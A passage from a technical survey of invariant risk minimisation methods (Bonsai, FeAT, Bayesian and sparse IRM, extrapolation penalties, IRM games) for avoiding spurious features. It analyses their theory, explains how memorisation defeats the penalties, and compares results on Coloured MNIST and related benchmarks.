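The *discovery* stage trains a series of networks. The first learns by ERM, and the algorithm divides the training examples into those this network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. A new network, trained from scratch, then minimises the highest of its average losses on these groups. On Coloured MNIST, the first network relies on colour, so its mistakes are mostly images whose colour contradicts the label. A second network that used colour would fail on that group, whereas predictions based on the digit are right about 75% of the time in both groups. Each further round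 adds two new groups, the examples the latest network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies.

The *synthesis* stage trains one new network to reproduce the predictions of every discovered network, using a shared representation and a separate linear head for each. The algorithm then discards the heads. IRMv1 or another method starts from the shared representation, which it can adjust further or leave frozen while it trains the layers on top.

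The table gives test accuracy on standard Coloured MNIST for several methods and four starting points. Bonsai used two discovery rounds, and the researchers again chose the settings using test data.

| Method | Random start | ERM warm-up | Bonsai | Bonsai, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
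| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

A well-timed ERM warm-up worked nearly as well as Bonsai for IRMv1, REx and Fishr. But IGA gained almost 20 points from Bonsai, so a comparison after an ordinary warm-up would have badly underrated it. IRMv1 did better with the Bonsai features frozen than when it could change them, which fits the finding that the penalty does not reliably preserve a good solution.

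Bonsai's second round learns what the first network missed, which on Coloured MNIST happens to be the right feature. To test whether the method depends on this coincidence, the researchers made the digit more predictive than the colour. With frozen Bonsai features, IRMv1 then reached 80.3% accuracy and REx 84.0%. A competing method that assumes the second-easiest feature is the right one scored 51.0%, compared with 70.9% on the standard task.

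On Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, IRMv1's accuracy rose from 68.6% after an ERM warm-up to 78.0% on frozen Bonsai features, with settings chosen on data from the training hospitals. ERM's accuracy also rose, from 66.6% to 78.2%, so the improvement came from the features and not the penalty. A third round of feature discovery lowered both results to about 73%, because it found weaker features that the final network also had to represent.

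Chen, Huang and colleagues developed feature augmented training (FeAT), which needs less computation and keeps the same feature extractor throughout. Each round adds a new head and trains the network on the examples it previously got wrong, while the earlier head must stay accurate on the examples it got right so that the network retains the old features. On standard Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 scored 70.6% with frozen FeAT features, 70.3% with frozen Bonsai features and 67.3% after an ordinary warm-up. On the low-noise task, the scores were 82.3%, 76.7% and 76.9%, in the same order.

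FeAT's test accuracy depends heavily on the number of rounds. On the standard task, it was 11% after one round, 71% after two and 10% after three. A researcher can detect the third-round failure without test data, because accuracy on the examples set aside to preserve old features also fell, from 88% to 44%.

FeAT improved features less on natural data. To measure feature quality, Chen, Huang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, where possible on data without the spurious correlation. Camelyon17 has no suitable data for this, so they used a random split of its training and test data. Accuracy on Camelyon17 was 95.1% with ERM features and 95.3% with FeAT features. The gain was at most 1.6 points on any of the five datasets they tested this way. ERM had apparently already learned most of the useful features in these datasets, even if its own classifier used them poorly.

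### Removing a shortcut or only shrinking it

The starting features and the schedule determine which solutions training can reach. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, instead studied the solutions training settles on, and asked whether a large enough $\lambda$ removes a shortcut completely. They borrowed a physics theory of how a magnet loses its magnetisation as it heats up. Near the critical temperature the magnetisation is small, so the first few terms of a power series are enough to predict when it vanishes. In their analogy, the penalty weight is the temperature and the shortcut's influence on the model is the magnetisation.

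Their simplest model has one feature, whose influence on the prediction is the product $uv$ of two trained weights, one in each layer. Apart from a constant, the training objective is

$$-a\,uv + \frac{m+\lambda_4\gamma}{2}\,(uv)^2 + \frac{\mu+\lambda_2\gamma}{2}\,u^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\,v^2.$$

Here $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $m$ is the curvature of the loss, and $\gamma$ measures how much the feature varies between environments. The constant $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The invariance penalty can be a quadratic term with weight $\lambda_2$ or a quartic term with weight $\lambda_4$.

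The difference shows when $u$ and $v$ are small. Halving both weights divides the benefit of the feature, $a\,uv$, by four. It also divides the quadratic penalty by four, so a large enough $\lambda_2$ outweighs the benefit all the way down to zero. It divides the quartic penalty by sixteen, so close to zero the benefit always wins and some of the shortcut survives. The quadratic term removes the feature at the critical strength

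$$\lambda_c = \frac{a^2/\mu - \mu}{\gamma}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 1$, this is $0.25/0.2 - 0.2 = 1.05$. Setting $m = 2.25$ gives the following values for the feature's remaining influence, $|uv|$, when only one of the two penalties is active:

| Penalty weight | Quadratic penalty | Quartic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
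| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

A feature that predicts the label equally well but varies a tenth as much between environments has a critical strength of 10.5. Any $\lambda_2$ between 1.05 and 10.5 therefore removes the shortcut and keeps the more stable feature. The critical strength also depends strongly on weight decay. With $\mu = 0.001$, it would be about 250 for the shortcut, and without weight decay no finite penalty would remove the shortcut.

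Wang, He and Cui expanded the IRMv1, REx and Fishr penalties in powers of the weights and found that each begins with a quartic term. The theory therefore predicts that these penalties reduce a shortcut's influence without fully removing it. IRMv1 also has higher-order terms of opposite signs, so the shortcut's influence may rise and fall, or drop suddenly, as $\lambda$ grows. The prediction for REx holds only if a model that uses no features has the same loss in every environment, as it does in Coloured MNIST.

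The leading terms also affect different features. In IRMv1, the coefficient is the average of $c_e^2$, where $c_e$ is the feature's link to the label in environment $e$. This average is positive even for an invariant feature, so a strong IRMv1 penalty holds every predictive feature near zero, as in the stalled training described above. In REx, the coefficient is the variance of $c_e$, which is zero for an invariant feature.

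The simplest experiments support the theory well. With one feature, models began to learn the shortcut within 0.000005 of the predicted point. Critical strengths estimated from trained models, without using the theory to choose the measurements, also agreed with the formula, but 24 of the 52 planned settings had too few usable measurements to include. That test covered penalties with a quadratic part, so it did not include IRMv1, REx or Fishr. In a separate one-feature test of several methods, including REx, the trained models retained close to the predicted amount of the shortcut. The curves for IRMv1, REx and Fishr also had roughly the predicted shapes in the two-weight model and in small neural networks.

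A test on MNIST images gave less clear results. The shortcut was a bright marker in the corner, which predicted the label in four training environments but was misleading at test time. The researchers applied the full penalty from the start, with no warm-up. In one version, the environments contained the same digit images and differed only in their markers, while in the other, each environment had its own images. The table gives results at selected penalty weights. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. With 25% label noise, a perfect digit classifier would have a test AUC of 0.75.

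| Digit images | Method | Response to marker (ERM = 1) | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every environment | ERM | 1 | 0.215 |
| | REx | 0.006 | 0.735 |
| | Fishr | 0.008 | 0.735 |
| Different in each environment | ERM | 1 | 0.217 |
| | REx | 0.088 | 0.545 |
| | Fishr | 0.150 | 0.552 |

With identical images, REx and Fishr reduced the marker's influence to less than 1% of its ERM level and kept the digit feature, so shrinking the shortcut was, in practice, almost as good as removing it. IRMv1 damaged the digit feature earlier. In the more realistic case of different images, the methods did little better than guessing. Raising Fishr's penalty tenfold cut the marker's influence to 0.013 but also damaged the digit feature, and test AUC stayed at 0.543.

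A likely reason is that the handwriting differed between environments, although the digit counts and label noise were the same. The features that a network extracts from the digits may therefore predict the label slightly better in one environment than in another, and a very strong penalty would then suppress them along with the marker. The same effect could explain why REx failed from a random start on Coloured MNIST, although its leading term should not suppress the digit. However, the version with different images also had only a quarter as many training examples in each environment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images.

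## Why large networks can satisfy the penalty without being invariant

Training computes the invariance penalty from a finite set of examples, and a large network can fit each of those examples separately. The penalty is then close to zero, regardless of which features the network uses on new inputs.

Suppose a network has memorised the label of every Coloured MNIST training image and classifies any other image by its colour, outputting $+1$ or $-1$. With half the squared error as the loss, the IRMv1 derivative is the average of $\phi(x)(\phi(x)-y)$. Every training image has $\phi(x)=y$, so the derivative is zero in both training environments. On fresh images from those environments, the derivative would be 0.2 and 0.4, and the network would misclassify 90% of images in the usual test environment.

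This differs from the two-bit failure, in which errors of opposite sign cancel even with unlimited data. A network that has memorised its training set makes no errors on it, so a stricter invariance condition does not help. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) proved in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that any network with zero loss in every training environment solves both the original IRM problem and IRMv1. Since the loss cannot be negative, no other head could do better in any environment. REx has the same weakness, because losses that are all zero have no variance.

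Memorising also makes colour the easier feature to rely on, because colour contradicts the training labels less often than the digit does. With 50,000 images, a network that follows colour has 7,500 exceptions to memorise, compared with 12,500 for one that follows the digit.

### A bound on the penalty

Networks rarely reach a loss of exactly zero, and with cross-entropy they never do. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis proved a bound for losses that are merely small. They assume that the loss is never negative and that, for a fixed $\phi$, the derivative of $R^e(w\cdot\phi)$ with respect to $w$ changes by at most $L$ times the change in $w$. If the training losses add up to at most $\delta$, then in every training environment

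$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\phi)\big|^2 \le 2L\delta.$$

This follows from considering one gradient step on $w$ with step size $1/L$. By the second assumption, the step lowers the loss by at least the squared derivative divided by $2L$. The loss was at most $\delta$ and cannot drop below zero, so the step lowers it by at most $\delta$.

When the loss is half the squared error, $L$ is the mean squared output. A network that outputs 0.9 times the label on every training image has $L = 0.81$ and a loss of 0.005 in each environment. The bound for one environment is $2 \times 0.81 \times 0.005 = 0.0081$. The derivative is $0.9 \times (0.9-1) = -0.09$, and its square is also 0.0081, so the bound is exact in this case. With a penalty weight of $10^6$, the weighted penalty would still be 8,100. But the network can remove the penalty by scaling up all its outputs, without relying any less on colour.

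With logistic loss, the penalty can vanish much faster than the bound. If every training image has a score of size 10 with the correct sign, the loss is 0.000045 and the squared derivative is $2 \times 10^{-7}$, about one ten-thousandth of the bound. Even with a weight of $10^6$, the penalty adds only 0.2 to the objective.

Yoshida and Slavakis think the main danger arises when the environments are similar, since spurious features alone can then give a low loss. Colour alone cannot do this in Coloured MNIST. For the predictor that outputs 0.7 times the colour, the two losses sum to 0.51, and the bound on the squared derivative is 0.50, about a hundred times its actual value. The theorem is therefore of little use for Coloured MNIST until the network has memorised most of the exceptions.

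A better penalty may not be enough if the network still fits its training data perfectly. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) studied linear classifiers with more input features than training examples. The inputs contain a stable signal, a spurious signal whose strength and direction vary between environments, and noise. For any small target error, there are settings in which a two-stage algorithm meets the target without fitting the data perfectly. In these settings, every learning rule that separates the training data by a given margin does no better than guessing in some environment. Both results hold with at least 99% probability. An invariant classifier that separates the data exists, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that separate the data. The proof relies on signals pointing in random directions, and in some cases it needs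 the spurious signal to be stronger than the stable one, so it does not show that every large network must fail.

### The effect of network size and training set size

Zhang and colleagues varied the width of the network's hidden layers on Coloured MNIST, where the standard is 390 units. Nearly every method lost average accuracy above that width. From 800 units upwards, the methods that performed best were Bayesian IRM, sparse IRM and BLOC-IRM, their own method for learning a single shared classifier.

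*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives test accuracies by network width and training set size. Its method, sparse IRM, trains only some of the network's weights.

| Training images | Method | Width 64 | Width 160 | Width 390 | Width 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | IRMv1 | 59.8% | 68.5% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| | Sparse IRM | 63.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 73.6% |
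| | ERM without the colour cue | 72.6% | 72.9% | 73.0% | 74.5% |
| 20,000 | IRMv1 | 55.6% | 62.4% | 47.3% | 36.8% |
| | Sparse IRM | 64.7% | 65.9% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| | ERM without the colour cue | 66.9% | 67.3% | 70.0% | 71.6% |

Wider networks helped ERM when there was no colour cue, but IRMv1 did best at a width of 160, so the standard width was already too large. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, performance declined only above a width of 390. The two groups used different training schedules and penalty weights, which may explain the difference.

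Training accuracy gives more direct evidence of memorisation. On a ten-class version of Coloured MNIST with 20% label noise, a perfect digit classifier would match about 80% of the training labels, and a classifier using only colour would match about 85%. As Zhou and colleagues widened the network from 64 to 640 units, IRMv1's training accuracy rose from 77.0% to 89.8%. Its test accuracy peaked at 65.0% and then fell to 57.5%.

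Lin and colleagues kept the width at 390 and reduced the data from 50,000 images to 10,000. IRMv1's test accuracy fell from 67.5% to 35.6%. The accuracy of a network trained without the colour cue fell only from 72.5% to 67.0%, so the difficulty of learning digits from fewer images explains little of IRMv1's loss.

They also measured an invariance penalty during ordinary ERM training without adding it to the objective. As the network memorised its data, the penalty fell towards zero, but 60–70% of its test predictions still depended on colour. The penalty vanished sooner in wider networks and with less data. When they trained with IRMv1, REx or a third method, the penalties again went to zero, but 20–40% of predictions still depended on colour.

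Weight decay and early stopping, two ordinary remedies for overfitting, stopped the network from memorising but did not make it learn the digit. With 10,000 images and no weight decay, IRMv1 had 95.2% training accuracy and 21.8% test accuracy. Weight decay of 0.01 changed these to 65.3% and 49.8%, and at 0.1 both were about 50%. Early stopping raised the best test accuracy only to 50.7%.

### Bayesian IRM

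Lin and colleagues' correction replaces the single head with a *posterior*, a probability distribution over heads that favours those that fit the data. Let $q$ be the posterior given the pooled training data and $q_e$ the posterior given environment $e$ alone, both computed from the features that $\phi$ produces. Written as a loss, the Bayesian IRM objective is

$$\min_\phi \sum_e \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}[R^e(w\circ\phi)] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}[R^e(w\circ\phi)] - \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q_e}[R^e(w\circ\phi)]\Big)\Big\}.$$

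The penalty measures how much better a head fits an environment when it is adapted to that environment alone rather than to all of them. If $\phi$ passes colour to the head, a head adapted to one environment has an advantage there, because the best use of colour differs between environments.

Exact posteriors would take too much computation, so the method approximates $q$ with a normal distribution whose coordinates are independent. It obtains $q_e$ by moving the mean of $q$ one gradient step towards a better fit to environment $e$. It samples heads from both distributions with the same random noise, so most of the sampling error cancels in the difference. With separate noise, the error would not shrink as the data grew, and late in training it could exceed the penalty.

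For a small gradient step, this penalty is roughly the squared gradient of the loss averaged over many heads, so it is close to IRMv1. Because of the averaging, a memorised fit must now work for a range of heads. For the network with correct scores of size 10, the logistic derivative at $w = 1$ has size 0.00045. If $w$ varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of the heads have the wrong sign and misclassify every image with high confidence, so the averaged derivative has size 0.30.

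This protection depends on the posterior staying wide. Lin and colleagues proved that the penalty tends to zero for features without spurious information as the amount of data grows, but their proof does not rule out a small penalty for a network that has memorised its data. The experiments are still encouraging, because with 10,000 images Bayesian IRM reached 66.4% test accuracy, close to the 67.0% of the network trained without the colour cue. Widening the network from 64 to 1,024 units with the same number of images lowered Bayesian IRM's accuracy from 67.4% to 63.5%, while REx fell from 55.2% to 32.4%. Bayesian IRM took 1.5 times as long to train as IRMv1 on the small network and 1.1 times as long on ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11.7 million parameters.

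### Sparse IRM

Zhou and colleagues first showed how the problem arises in a linear model with invariant features, spurious features and features that are pure noise. If the spurious and noise features together outnumber the training examples, the model can use them to fit every label. With 200 training examples split evenly between two environments, a model can use 5 spurious and 200 noise features to bring the whole IRMv1 objective to zero without any invariant feature. This holds no matter how the environments differ, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold on the number of environments assumes unlimited data.

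Sparse IRM attaches a mask $m_i \in \{0,1\}$ to each weight and allows at most $K$ masks to equal 1. Gradient descent cannot optimise such on-off choices directly, so the method learns a probability $s_i$ that each weight is active:

1. Each training step draws a random mask, using a smooth approximation that lets gradients pass through the draw.
2. The step updates the probabilities $s_i$ and adjusts them so that their sum is at most $K$. The experiments set $K$ to half the number of weights.
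3. The step updates the weights, and at the end of training one last draw gives the final subnetwork.

An earlier method, MRM, trains the full network first and prunes it afterwards. Zhou and colleagues argue that the network may already have dropped its invariant features before pruning starts. On Coloured Object, which places objects on coloured backgrounds, ResNet-18 reached 72.5% accuracy with IRMv1, 58.4% with MRM and 87.4% with sparse IRM.

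The best evidence that sparse IRM removes colour is a test in which Zhou and colleagues trained a new classifier to predict colour from the features of their 640-unit networks, using images where colour had no link to the label. The classifier was 89% accurate with IRMv1's features, 83% with MRM's and 50% with sparse IRM's, which is no better than guessing. Sparsity alone did not remove colour, since ERM with the same masks scored about 23% on Coloured MNIST.

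However, the limit on the number of weights cannot be the whole explanation. Sparse IRM scored 73.6% with half of the 640-unit network's weights, or about 331,000 of 661,000. IRMv1 scored only 63.2% in the full 390-unit network, which has fewer weights (305,000). The changing random masks may matter too, because they make it harder for the network to store individual examples. Training a full network with random masks but no limit on the final number of weights would help to separate the two effects.

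Zhou and colleagues' theorem states that, in the linear model, a search limited to the right number of features finds the invariant ones, and that the data needed grow only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Du and Banerjee, in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025), found that the proof mixes up sample averages and population averages. Their corrected result keeps the logarithmic dependence and adds a polynomial dependence on the number of invariant features. The search is impractical, since there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 features out of 100. The search also selects features, whereas sparse IRM masks weights and leaves the last layer dense. Du and Banerjee instead make the last layer sparse, with an algorithm that repeatedly takes a gradient step and keeps only the largest coefficients. This is faster and works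 with pretrained networks.

Zhang and colleagues found much smaller gains from both corrections when they averaged accuracy over 19 test environments. On Coloured Object, IRMv1 scored 64.4%, sparse IRM 65.0% and Bayesian IRM 65.1%. On CIFAR-MNIST, which joins a photograph to a misleading digit, the scores were 61.5%, 62.2% and 63.0%. They wrote their own version of sparse IRM because its code was not yet public. Their test environments were also less extreme, on average, than the single reversed environment in the original experiments.

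### Penalties that imitate unseen environments

Yoshida and Slavakis extend the idea behind REx from losses to the IRMv1 penalty. They start from the average squared derivative of single examples, introduced under batch size:

$$J_e(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\ell(w\,\phi(X),Y)\big|^2\Big].$$

Because $J_e$ is a plain average over the data, a weighted sum of the $J_e$ is the penalty for a mixture of the environments. Negative weights imitate environments outside the training range. With $m$ training environments, the two new penalties are

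$$C_{\mathrm{mm}} = (1 - m\,\alpha_{\min})\max_e J_e + \alpha_{\min}\sum_e J_e, \qquad C_{\mathrm{v}} = \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(J_1,\dots,J_m) + \sum_e J_e.$$

mm-IRMv1 uses $C_{\mathrm{mm}}$, the largest penalty over all mixtures whose weights sum to 1 and are each at least $\alpha_{\min}$. v-IRMv1 uses $C_{\mathrm{v}}$, which uses variance to penalise differences between environments.

In Coloured MNIST, weighting the training environments by $-1$ and $2$ simulates an environment with a colour flip rate of $-0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3$. Simulating the test environment's rate of 0.9 would take weights of $-7$ and $8$. Yoshida and Slavakis searched values of $\alpha_{\min}$ from $-0.1$ to $-1$ on images, so the simulated environments stayed far from the test environment.

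The theorem also applies to the new penalties. Applying its proof to one example at a time gives $J_e \le 2L\delta$, if $L$ now covers every example, so a network that has memorised everything has no penalty under either method. $J_e$ does, however, prevent cancellation between examples. The variance term also resembles REx, because $J_e$ equals $2c^2R^e$ when the loss is half the squared error and the outputs are $\pm c$. Some of v-IRMv1's gain may therefore come from comparing losses, but the comparison on images did not include REx.

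Yoshida and Slavakis first used a simulated linear regression task whose inputs are five causes and five effects of the target. A number $e$ defines each environment by setting the spread of the causes and the noise in the effects. The correct model gives each cause a coefficient of 1 and each effect a coefficient of 0. The table shows the mean squared error of the learned coefficients, with standard deviations over three runs.

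| Environments | Method | Error on causes | Error on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | IRMv1 | 0.49 ± 0.84 | 0.21 ± 0.35 |
| | v-IRMv1 | 0.41 ± 0.65 | 0.22 ± 0.33 |
| | mm-IRMv1 | 0.22 ± 0.37 | 0.13 ± 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | IRMv1 | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.46 ± 0.03 |
| | v-IRMv1 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.36 ± 0.08 |
| | mm-IRMv1 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.21 ± 0.06 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | IRMv1 | 1.42 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.07 |
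| | v-IRMv1 | 1.15 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.03 |
| | mm-IRMv1 | 1.01 ± 0.31 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |

All three methods got worse as the environments became more alike. mm-IRMv1 helped most clearly in the middle case, where it cut IRMv1's error on the causes by 72%. In the most similar case, its error of 1.01 is no better than that of a model that ignores the causes. Adding environments within a narrow range did not fix IRMv1. With five environments from 0.1 to 0.5, its error on the causes was 1.18, against 0.78 for v-IRMv1 and 0.74 for mm-IRMv1. The model has ten coefficients and at least 2,000 training examples, so these results concern similar environments, not network size.

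The image experiments used ResNet-18 on four datasets. PACS contains photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, with the paintings reserved for testing. VLCS combines four photograph collections, with one reserved for testing. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. All values are percentages, with standard deviations over three runs.

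| Measure | Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Coloured MNIST | 30.9 ± 0.6 | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 68.1 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 0.6 |
| | Coloured Fashion-MNIST | 28.4 ± 0.1 | 74.3 ± 1.1 | 74.8 ± 0.5 | 73.5 ± 0.4 |
| | PACS | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 75.5 ± 1.4 | 75.9 ± 3.8 | 72.7 ± 3.9 |
| | VLCS | 57.7 ± 0.3 | 58.4 ± 0.5 | 58.4 ± 2.1 | 59.0 ± 1.1 |
| Calibration error | Coloured MNIST | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 10.4 ± 0.3 | 10.5 ± 0.5 | 10.5 ± 0.9 |
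| | Coloured Fashion-MNIST | 54.4 ± 0.3 | 17.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 1.0 | 13.8 ± 0.6 |
| | PACS | 12.8 ± 1.0 | 14.7 ± 1.5 | 12.9 ± 2.8 | 16.6 ± 3.6 |
| | VLCS | 22.1 ± 0.1 | 22.8 ± 0.2 | 23.0 ± 1.3 | 19.8 ± 0.6 |

Averaged over the four datasets, v-IRMv1 was 1.1 points more accurate than IRMv1, but almost 80% of that gain came from Coloured MNIST. On PACS, ERM (76.7%) was more accurate than all three invariance methods, including IRMv1 (75.5%). The new methods' standard deviations there were almost four points, so v-IRMv1's 0.4-point lead over IRMv1 is not evidence that it is better. The accuracy differences on VLCS were also small, given only three runs.

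The 3.4-point gain on Coloured MNIST is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison favoured the new methods. Each had an extra setting with ten candidate values, and on the two coloured datasets Yoshida and Slavakis chose the value using data from the test environment.

Calibration improved mainly with mm-IRMv1, on Coloured Fashion-MNIST and VLCS. The average calibration error was 16.4% for IRMv1, 16.1% for v-IRMv1 and 15.2% for mm-IRMv1, and the order was the same on a second calibration measure. The variance penalty also raised the average accuracy of Bayesian IRM from 68.8% to 69.5% and that of BLOC-IRM from 64.2% to 65.7%.

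**Small and large networks.** Which new penalty did better on Coloured MNIST depended on the network:

| Network | Parameters | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 0.3 million | 65.7 ± 1.6% | 65.9 ± 1.6% | 67.0 ± 1.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 64.7 ± 0.5% | 68.1 ± 0.4% | 66.8 ± 0.6% |

Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the reversal to the maximum in $C_{\mathrm{mm}}$. The gradient changes abruptly whenever a different environment becomes the worst, and they expect this to do more harm in a large network. But mm-IRMv1 scored almost the same in both networks, and the ranking changed because v-IRMv1 improved by 2.2 points. The differences in the small network are also within the variation between runs.

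In Yoshida and Slavakis's experiments, IRMv1 lost only one point in a network almost forty times larger, but in Zhou and colleagues' experiments it lost eight points when the width grew from 160 to 640. The number of parameters therefore doesn't reliably predict how badly the penalty will fail. Yoshida and Slavakis trained on full batches and made only 500 updates, which may have left ResNet-18 too little time to memorise its training set. Training accuracy would help to settle this. Measuring the penalty on held-out images from the training environments would also help, because a network cannot lower that value by memorising its training images.

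## From one classifier per environment to a single classifier

IRM requires one head that is optimal in every environment, and IRMv1 approximates this with a fixed scalar head and a penalty. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) removes the penalty and gives each training environment its own head. The model's prediction is the average of the heads' outputs.

### Invariance as an equilibrium

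Suppose there are $m$ training environments with heads $w^1,\dots,w^m$. Training looks for heads such that changing only one of them cannot lower the loss in its own environment:

$$w^e \in \arg\min_{v}\; R^e\Big(\tfrac{1}{m}\Big[v + \sum_{q\neq e} w^q\Big]\circ\phi\Big) \quad \text{for every training environment } e.$$

In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Here the players are the environments and their choices are the heads. The full problem also involves choosing $\phi$ to minimise the total loss of the averaged predictor.

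Ahuja and colleagues proved that the equilibria give exactly the invariant predictors of IRM, provided that sums and multiples of allowed heads are also allowed. Suppose some head $v$ has a lower loss in environment $e$ than the average head does. Replacing $w^e$ with $mv - \sum_{q\neq e} w^q$ makes the average equal to $v$, so the original heads were not an equilibrium. Conversely, if the average is the best possible head in every environment, changing one environment's head cannot lower its loss. The theorem covers linear heads and many non-linear ones, whereas IRMv1 allows only linear heads.

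The theorem does not determine the individual heads, as the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST shows when the loss is half the squared error. If $\phi$ passes on only the digit group, the best weight is 0.5 in both environments. Any two heads that average 0.5 are then an equilibrium, including 5 and −4. Neither 5 nor −4 is a sensible classifier alone, so the model needs both heads to make a prediction. If $\phi$ passes on only the colour, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.6, and there is no equilibrium because the average cannot equal both.

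Zhang and colleagues objected that such an ensemble departs from IRM's aim of a single invariant predictor. The objection is weak at an exact equilibrium, because the average is then a single head that is optimal in every environment. Linear heads can be merged by averaging their weights. For neural-network heads, averaging the weights generally gives a different function from averaging the outputs, so the model has to keep all the networks. Training may never reach an equilibrium, though, which is the more serious problem.

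### Training that oscillates

Training updates the heads in turn, using a gradient step that lowers the loss in each head's own environment while the other heads stay fixed. In one version, $\phi$ is the identity, so the heads receive the raw input. In the other, training also occasionally updates $\phi$ to lower the total loss. Ahuja and colleagues knew of no method that guarantees an equilibrium in such games.

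The colour-only example shows how the turns can go on for ever. If both heads start at zero and each turn finds the exact best response, the values are:

| Turn | First head | Second head | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Second environment | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| First environment | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Second environment | 2.0 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

The heads move further apart in every round, while their average alternates between the two environments' best weights. Limiting the size of the heads stops them moving apart, but the classifier still uses colour. With a limit of 2, the last row is an equilibrium, although its average of 0.6 is best only in the second environment. Ahuja and colleagues proved that bounded linear heads with a convex loss always have an equilibrium, but that it is guaranteed to be invariant only if no head is at its limit. A follow-up,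 *Linear Regression Games* (2020), proves convergence to approximate solutions for linear regression.

A further theorem supports fixing $\phi$ as the identity, but it covers only invertible representations, which cannot discard colour. In the two-bit version, the best weights on digit and colour are (0.21, 0.71) in the first environment and (0.35, 0.49) in the second. The game with a fixed $\phi$ therefore has no equilibrium, and exact best responses would alternate between two predictors that both go by colour when colour and digit disagree. Training $\phi$ does not clearly solve this, because its update lowers the average loss, as in ERM, and does not directly move $\phi$ towards representations that have an equilibrium.

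Training on images did oscillate. On Coloured Fashion-MNIST, training accuracy moved between about 88%, when the model relied heavily on colour, and about 75%, when it relied on colour much less. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the low-accuracy state, using a threshold chosen after looking at the accuracy curve. The good test results therefore depend on this stopping rule as well as on the game. The rule also assumes that the state with lower training accuracy is the better one, which is true of these datasets by design.

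They compared the methods on four datasets, with ten runs each. Coloured Desprites replaces the digits with simple shapes, and Structured Noise Fashion-MNIST replaces colour with small patches of noise whose position predicts the label. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | Game, fixed $\phi$ | Game, trained $\phi$ | ERM without the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
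| Coloured MNIST | 10.5% | 62.8 ± 9.6% | 59.9 ± 2.7% | 49.1 ± 3.4% | 71.4% |
| Coloured Fashion-MNIST | 22.5% | 55.3 ± 12.4% | 69.3 ± 5.8% | 70.2 ± 1.5% | 74.7% |
| Coloured Desprites | 10.0% | 51.8 ± 6.0% | 48.6 ± 3.1% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 67.0% |
| Structured Noise Fashion-MNIST | 20.1% | 63.9 ± 11.0% | 62.0 ± 2.0% | 61.5 ± 0.5% | 74.7% |

The games varied much less between runs than IRMv1 did, but they were clearly more accurate only on Coloured Fashion-MNIST. The very stable 50.0% accuracy on Coloured Desprites is no better than guessing. On the structured-noise data, the game with a trained $\phi$ had 47.7% accuracy in training and 61.5% at test time. A predictor that used only the clothing would do about equally well in both, so this one had apparently learned the opposite of the training correlation between noise patches and labels, which helps when the test environment reverses that correlation.

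### Averaging the heads into one

Zhang and colleagues returned to a single head with BLOC-IRM, short for bi-level optimisation with consensus. Each environment still has its own head, but that head now minimises the environment's loss by itself and not as part of an ensemble. The model then uses the average, or consensus, of these heads:

$$w^e(\phi) \in \arg\min_v R^e(v\circ\phi), \qquad w^*(\phi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_e w^e(\phi).$$

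The representation minimises the loss of the consensus head plus a penalty on its gradient in each environment:

$$\min_\phi \sum_e \Big[R^e\big(w^*(\phi)\circ\phi\big) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_w R^e\big(w^*(\phi)\circ\phi\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The penalty is necessary because averaging heads that are each good in their own environment may not give a head that is good in any environment. If $\phi$ passes on only the colour, the heads are 0.8 and 0.6, and their average is 0.7. At 0.7, the derivatives in the two environments are −0.1 and +0.1. If $\phi$ passes on only the digit, both heads are 0.5 and both derivatives are zero. On the Coloured MNIST images, Zhang and colleagues found that the corresponding gradients stayed large without the penalty and soon approached zero with it.

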